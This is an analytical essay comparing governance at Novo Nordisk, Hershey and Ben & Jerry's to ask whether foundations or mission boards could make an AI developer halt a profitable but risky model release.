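The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a nonprofit that awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner (DKK) in 2024, mainly for science and humanitarian work. It owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which holds all of Novo Nordisk's A shares. The public can buy only B shares, which trade in Copenhagen and New York and each carry a tenth as many votes as an A share. The table uses the totals in Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025).

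| Class | Number of shares | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.07 billion | 24% | 76% |
| B | 3.39 billion | 76% | 24% |

Novo Holdings also owns some B shares. At the end of 2024 it owned 28.1% of the company and held 77.1% of the votes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*. Its financial stake is close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26%.

The foundation's articles forbid it from giving up the A shares, so nobody can buy control of Novo Nordisk at any price. This rules out the kind of takeover in Tallarita's argument about amoral drift.

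The foundation still has good reason to care about profits. Novo Nordisk paid a dividend of DKK 11.70 a share for 2025. On the foundation's 28.1% of the shares, that comes to about DKK 14.7 billion, more than it gave away in 2024. One of the foundation's formal purposes is to provide a stable basis for the company's commercial activities, so helping Novo Nordisk sell more medicine is part of its mission.

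### The foundation replaces the board

Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable company by selling the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. By May 2025 its share price had fallen 53% in a year, and the foundation told the board it was dissatisfied, Fortune (2025) reported. The board had planned to replace the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, at a later date. It agreed to do so at once, after what Novo Nordisk described to investors as "careful consideration of the wishes from our main shareholder".

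The foundation then sought to change the board. The directors offered to add a few people with new skills, but the foundation wanted much larger changes. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides could not agree and that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected their replacements 24 days later. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and also chairs the foundation.

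His reasons were commercial. He said the old board had been "too slow" to recognize changes in the US market (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). The foundation supported the new chief executive's plan to cut 11% of the workforce.

Other shareholders could do little about it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, with a stake worth about $5.5 billion, abstained in November. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, had recommended abstaining. *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026) reports that the fund abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection. An analyst told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation's 77% of the votes gave it "carte blanche". But a fund manager whose firm owned shares told them a strong board might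 help and shareholders might accept weaker governance for a while.

The foundation also had a policy of supporting a chair who was independent of it, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* calls Sørensen's appointment a "temporary exception". The foundation had set this policy itself, so it could waive the policy when it became inconvenient. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation cannot drop its commitments to California's attorney general without the state's consent.

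Few people can hold the foundation to account. Existing board members choose seven of the board's ten members, and employees of the Novo companies elect the other three. The Danish Business Authority checks that the foundation obeys the law and its articles. The authority would presumably object if the foundation tried to sell its A shares, but not if it replaced a company's directors, which is an ordinary use of a majority vote.

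Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said the events at Novo Nordisk had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. If the foundation has "red lines", she said, the company needs to understand them (Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). An AI company's foundation could easily do the same, for example by telling managers in advance that it would replace any director who approved a model that had failed a particular security test.

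Novo Nordisk is good evidence that a foundation can remove the leaders of a very large listed company within months. OpenAI's directors had similar legal power in 2023 but failed to keep their chief executive out, because they faced a revolt by employees who were about to make a lot of money from their shares. Novo Nordisk's foundation was trying to raise the value of everyone's shares, and its candidate for chair already knew the business well. A foundation that halted a profitable product for a year might meet far more resistance. A foundation could also use its votes to dismiss directors who wanted to withdraw a dangerous drug, if it thought they were too cautious.

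### Hershey's trust tries to sell

In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife set up a trust to pay for a school for orphans in their Pennsylvania town. Nine years later he gave the trust control of his company. By 2002 it owned about a third of the company and had 77% of the votes.

On 25 July of that year, the trust announced that it might sell its entire stake. According to Education Week (2002), it said it had a duty to diversify so that the school's wealth would depend less on one company. Former pupils and residents of the town objected, as did the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who feared that a buyer would close factories. He asked a court to prevent the trust from committing itself to a sale.

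The trust argued that the attorney general had no authority to stop a lawful sale merely because it might hurt the public. Judge Warren Morgan disagreed. He reasoned that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of a charity, so the attorney general may ask whether the trustees are acting against the public interest even when the trust's own rules allow their actions. Two weeks later, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) upheld Morgan's order pausing the sale. The appeal court considered only whether he had reasonable grounds for the order and did not decide how far the attorney general's authority went.

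Two parts of Morgan's reasoning would also matter in a dispute over an AI model. Fisher could not prove that anybody would lose a job, but Morgan accepted a former Hershey chief executive's testimony that cuts were likely. He also weighed the harm of delaying the sale against the harm of wrongly allowing it. Bids were due within weeks, and the trust could have signed a contract a day or two later. The trust could still sell after a delay, but nobody could undo a completed sale, just as nobody can undo the release of a model whose weights anyone can copy.

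Fisher asked for the order on 23 August and received it by 4 September. The trustees later settled with him and voted against selling, rejecting a bid of about $12 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. In October, Morgan ordered them to tell the attorney general promptly if they again intended to sell control. He called the trust's board members "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve" (Just Food).

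### Did the attorney general help anyone?

Sitkoff and Klick (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, argue that Fisher did more harm than good. They used an event study, which compares a share's price movement after news with the movement expected from the wider market. Hershey's shares gained over 25% more than expected when the trust announced the sale, and lost nearly 12% after it abandoned the sale. They estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and left the trust, which exists to help needy children, about $850 million worse off.

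These figures cover only shareholders' losses. If a buyer had dismissed 1,000 workers and each had lost $50,000 a year for ten years, their losses would have totaled $500 million. That is well below $2.7 billion, so Sitkoff and Klick could be right even if Fisher's fears were justified. But the town might also have lost shops and tax revenue, and its houses might have lost value. The court had no estimate of any of this and relied on testimony that cuts were likely.

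Fisher was also running for governor. The people he protected were voters in his state, and most of the shareholders who lost money probably were not. An attorney general might be less eager to delay an AI model if its developer employed thousands of local people and the likely victims lived abroad.

Public supervision can also be weak when a charity most needs it. In 2016 the food company Mondelez bid $23 billion for Hershey. The trust was then under investigation, and it had dismissed an executive who pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Fortune (2016) reported that the attorney general, who would have had a say in any sale, was facing a controversy of her own. Hershey's board unanimously rejected the bid.

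In 2002 Fisher could act in time because the trust had announced its plans a month earlier and bidders were already touring factories. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI are not entitled to advance notice of a model's release, so even with powers like Fisher's they might act too late.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield built an ice cream company that campaigned on political causes. When they sold it to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000, the merger agreement created a board with authority over its social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever took charge of finances and operations.

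The arrangement worked without a major public dispute until 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year, Unilever sold the brand's local rights to an Israeli businessman, who could keep the ice cream on sale there. Ben & Jerry's sued, arguing that the board had the power to protect its brand and reputation, according to Fortune (2022).

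The two sides settled, but the board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it on political issues, including the war in Gaza. The board also accused Unilever of forcing out the chief executive and the chair, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever replied that the agreement allowed everything it had done.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares. A new nine-year limit for Ben & Jerry's directors, which counted years already served, ended the terms of three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*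 (2026)).

Magnum says the directors became "ineligible" under the rules, some because of the term limit and others for alleged misconduct. A limit that immediately removes the people suing the company is bound to look like a way of getting rid of them, even though term limits are common. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, wants its board members to serve no more than 12 years.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that Ben & Jerry's funds, joined the lawsuit after the parent company stopped its funding. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He allowed disputes over payments and the board's governance to continue, with Magnum as the main defendant.

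Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March, saying it had tried to intimidate her into leaving. In September, Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to free the brand.

### Why the written powers did not settle the disputes

The agreement divided power by subject, but many decisions concern both the mission and the business. For Ben & Jerry's, where to sell ice cream was a question of both sales and human rights, so each side could sincerely believe that the decision was its own. The same would happen at an AI company whose mission board controlled "safety" while managers controlled "products", because releasing a model involves both. Even OpenAI's safety committee, which has a clearer power, could face an argument over what counts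 as a safety issue.

The board also depended on the owner, which paid the bills and could influence who ran the company and who qualified as a director. A board with strong formal powers is still weak if the company it is supposed to restrain can change who sits on it.

The agreement was also hard to enforce. Castel ruled that the independent directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation could not sue on the company's behalf, according to Dairy Reporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The company could sue in its own name, but its remaining directors had little reason to sue its parent company. A future agreement could avoid this by stating that the mission directors may sue for the company, at its expense, even after they have been removed.

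Even if the board had clearly had the right to sue, suing would have been slow. Almost two years after it filed its 2024 lawsuit, Judge Castel was still deciding which claims could go ahead. A lawsuit that slow could not stop an AI company from releasing a model.

Fried and Reiter named "Ben & Jerry's risk" after this company because they worry about mission directors whom investors cannot replace. Until 2025, events supported that concern, since Unilever had bought a company whose directors could damage its sales and its relations with governments. The departures since then suggest the opposite danger, that an owner can eventually remove supposedly protected directors. Still, the board lasted about 25 years, so its written powers had some value while both sides were willing to cooperate.

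The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are in a stronger position because they elect directors of the main company and have no corporate parent above them. But Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it too depends partly on the goodwill of the people it supervises.

### Research on foundation-owned companies

Foundations control several other large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three co-authors compared many such companies with companies that had other owners. They found that the foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

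Low debt would make a safety pause easier. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year before interest, and a pause would halve those earnings. The one that owes $1 billion a year in interest could still pay it easily, but the one that owes $6 billion would have to borrow more or resume sales.

Managers who expect to keep their jobs may also be more willing to accept a bad year for the sake of caution. But low turnover could equally mean that foundations tolerate poor managers. Sørensen thought Novo Nordisk's board had reacted too slowly, and the foundation's response in 2025 was a sharp exception to the usual low turnover.

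Founders do not choose at random which companies to give to foundations, which weakens these comparisons. A founder whose business is failing has little to give. Suppose there are 100 companies, half strong and half weak. Over 40 years, 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones survive, whoever owns them. The founders of 20 of the strong companies give them to foundations.

| Owner | Companies | Survivors after 40 years | Survival rate |
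|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 20 strong | 16 | 80% |
| Others | 30 strong, 50 weak | 39 | 49% |

In this example, foundations appear to make companies much safer, although they have no effect. Researchers can adjust for size, age and industry, but they cannot easily measure how promising a company was when its founder gave it away.

The results may also apply poorly to AI developers, which need far more outside money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation wants to keep at least 25.5% of Novo Nordisk's capital. If the company sold new shares only to outsiders, those shares could make up at most about 9% of the enlarged company before the foundation's stake fell below that level. Investors in OpenAI's funding round that ended in March 2026 received roughly 14% of the company. A foundation that insists on a minimum stake can avoid dependence on investors, but its company may grow more slowly than its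 rivals.

Survival, debt and managers' turnover describe what happens to the company, which can last a century while its pollution harms its neighbors. They don't measure whether a foundation will accept a large loss to prevent harm to outsiders, which a safety pause may require.

Drug safety might offer a better test. Researchers could compare how long foundation-owned and other drug makers kept selling medicines that turned out to have dangerous side effects, counting from the first warnings. They would have to separate voluntary withdrawals from those that regulators ordered, and there may be too few cases for a firm answer.

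None of these three companies is a clear example of a foundation or mission board giving up substantial sales for the sake of outsiders. Novo Nordisk's foundation acted to improve sales, and at Hershey a public official protected the town from the trustees. The directors of Ben & Jerry's chose to give up sales in the West Bank for the sake of outsiders, but those sales were a tiny part of Unilever's business, and Unilever found a way to continue them.
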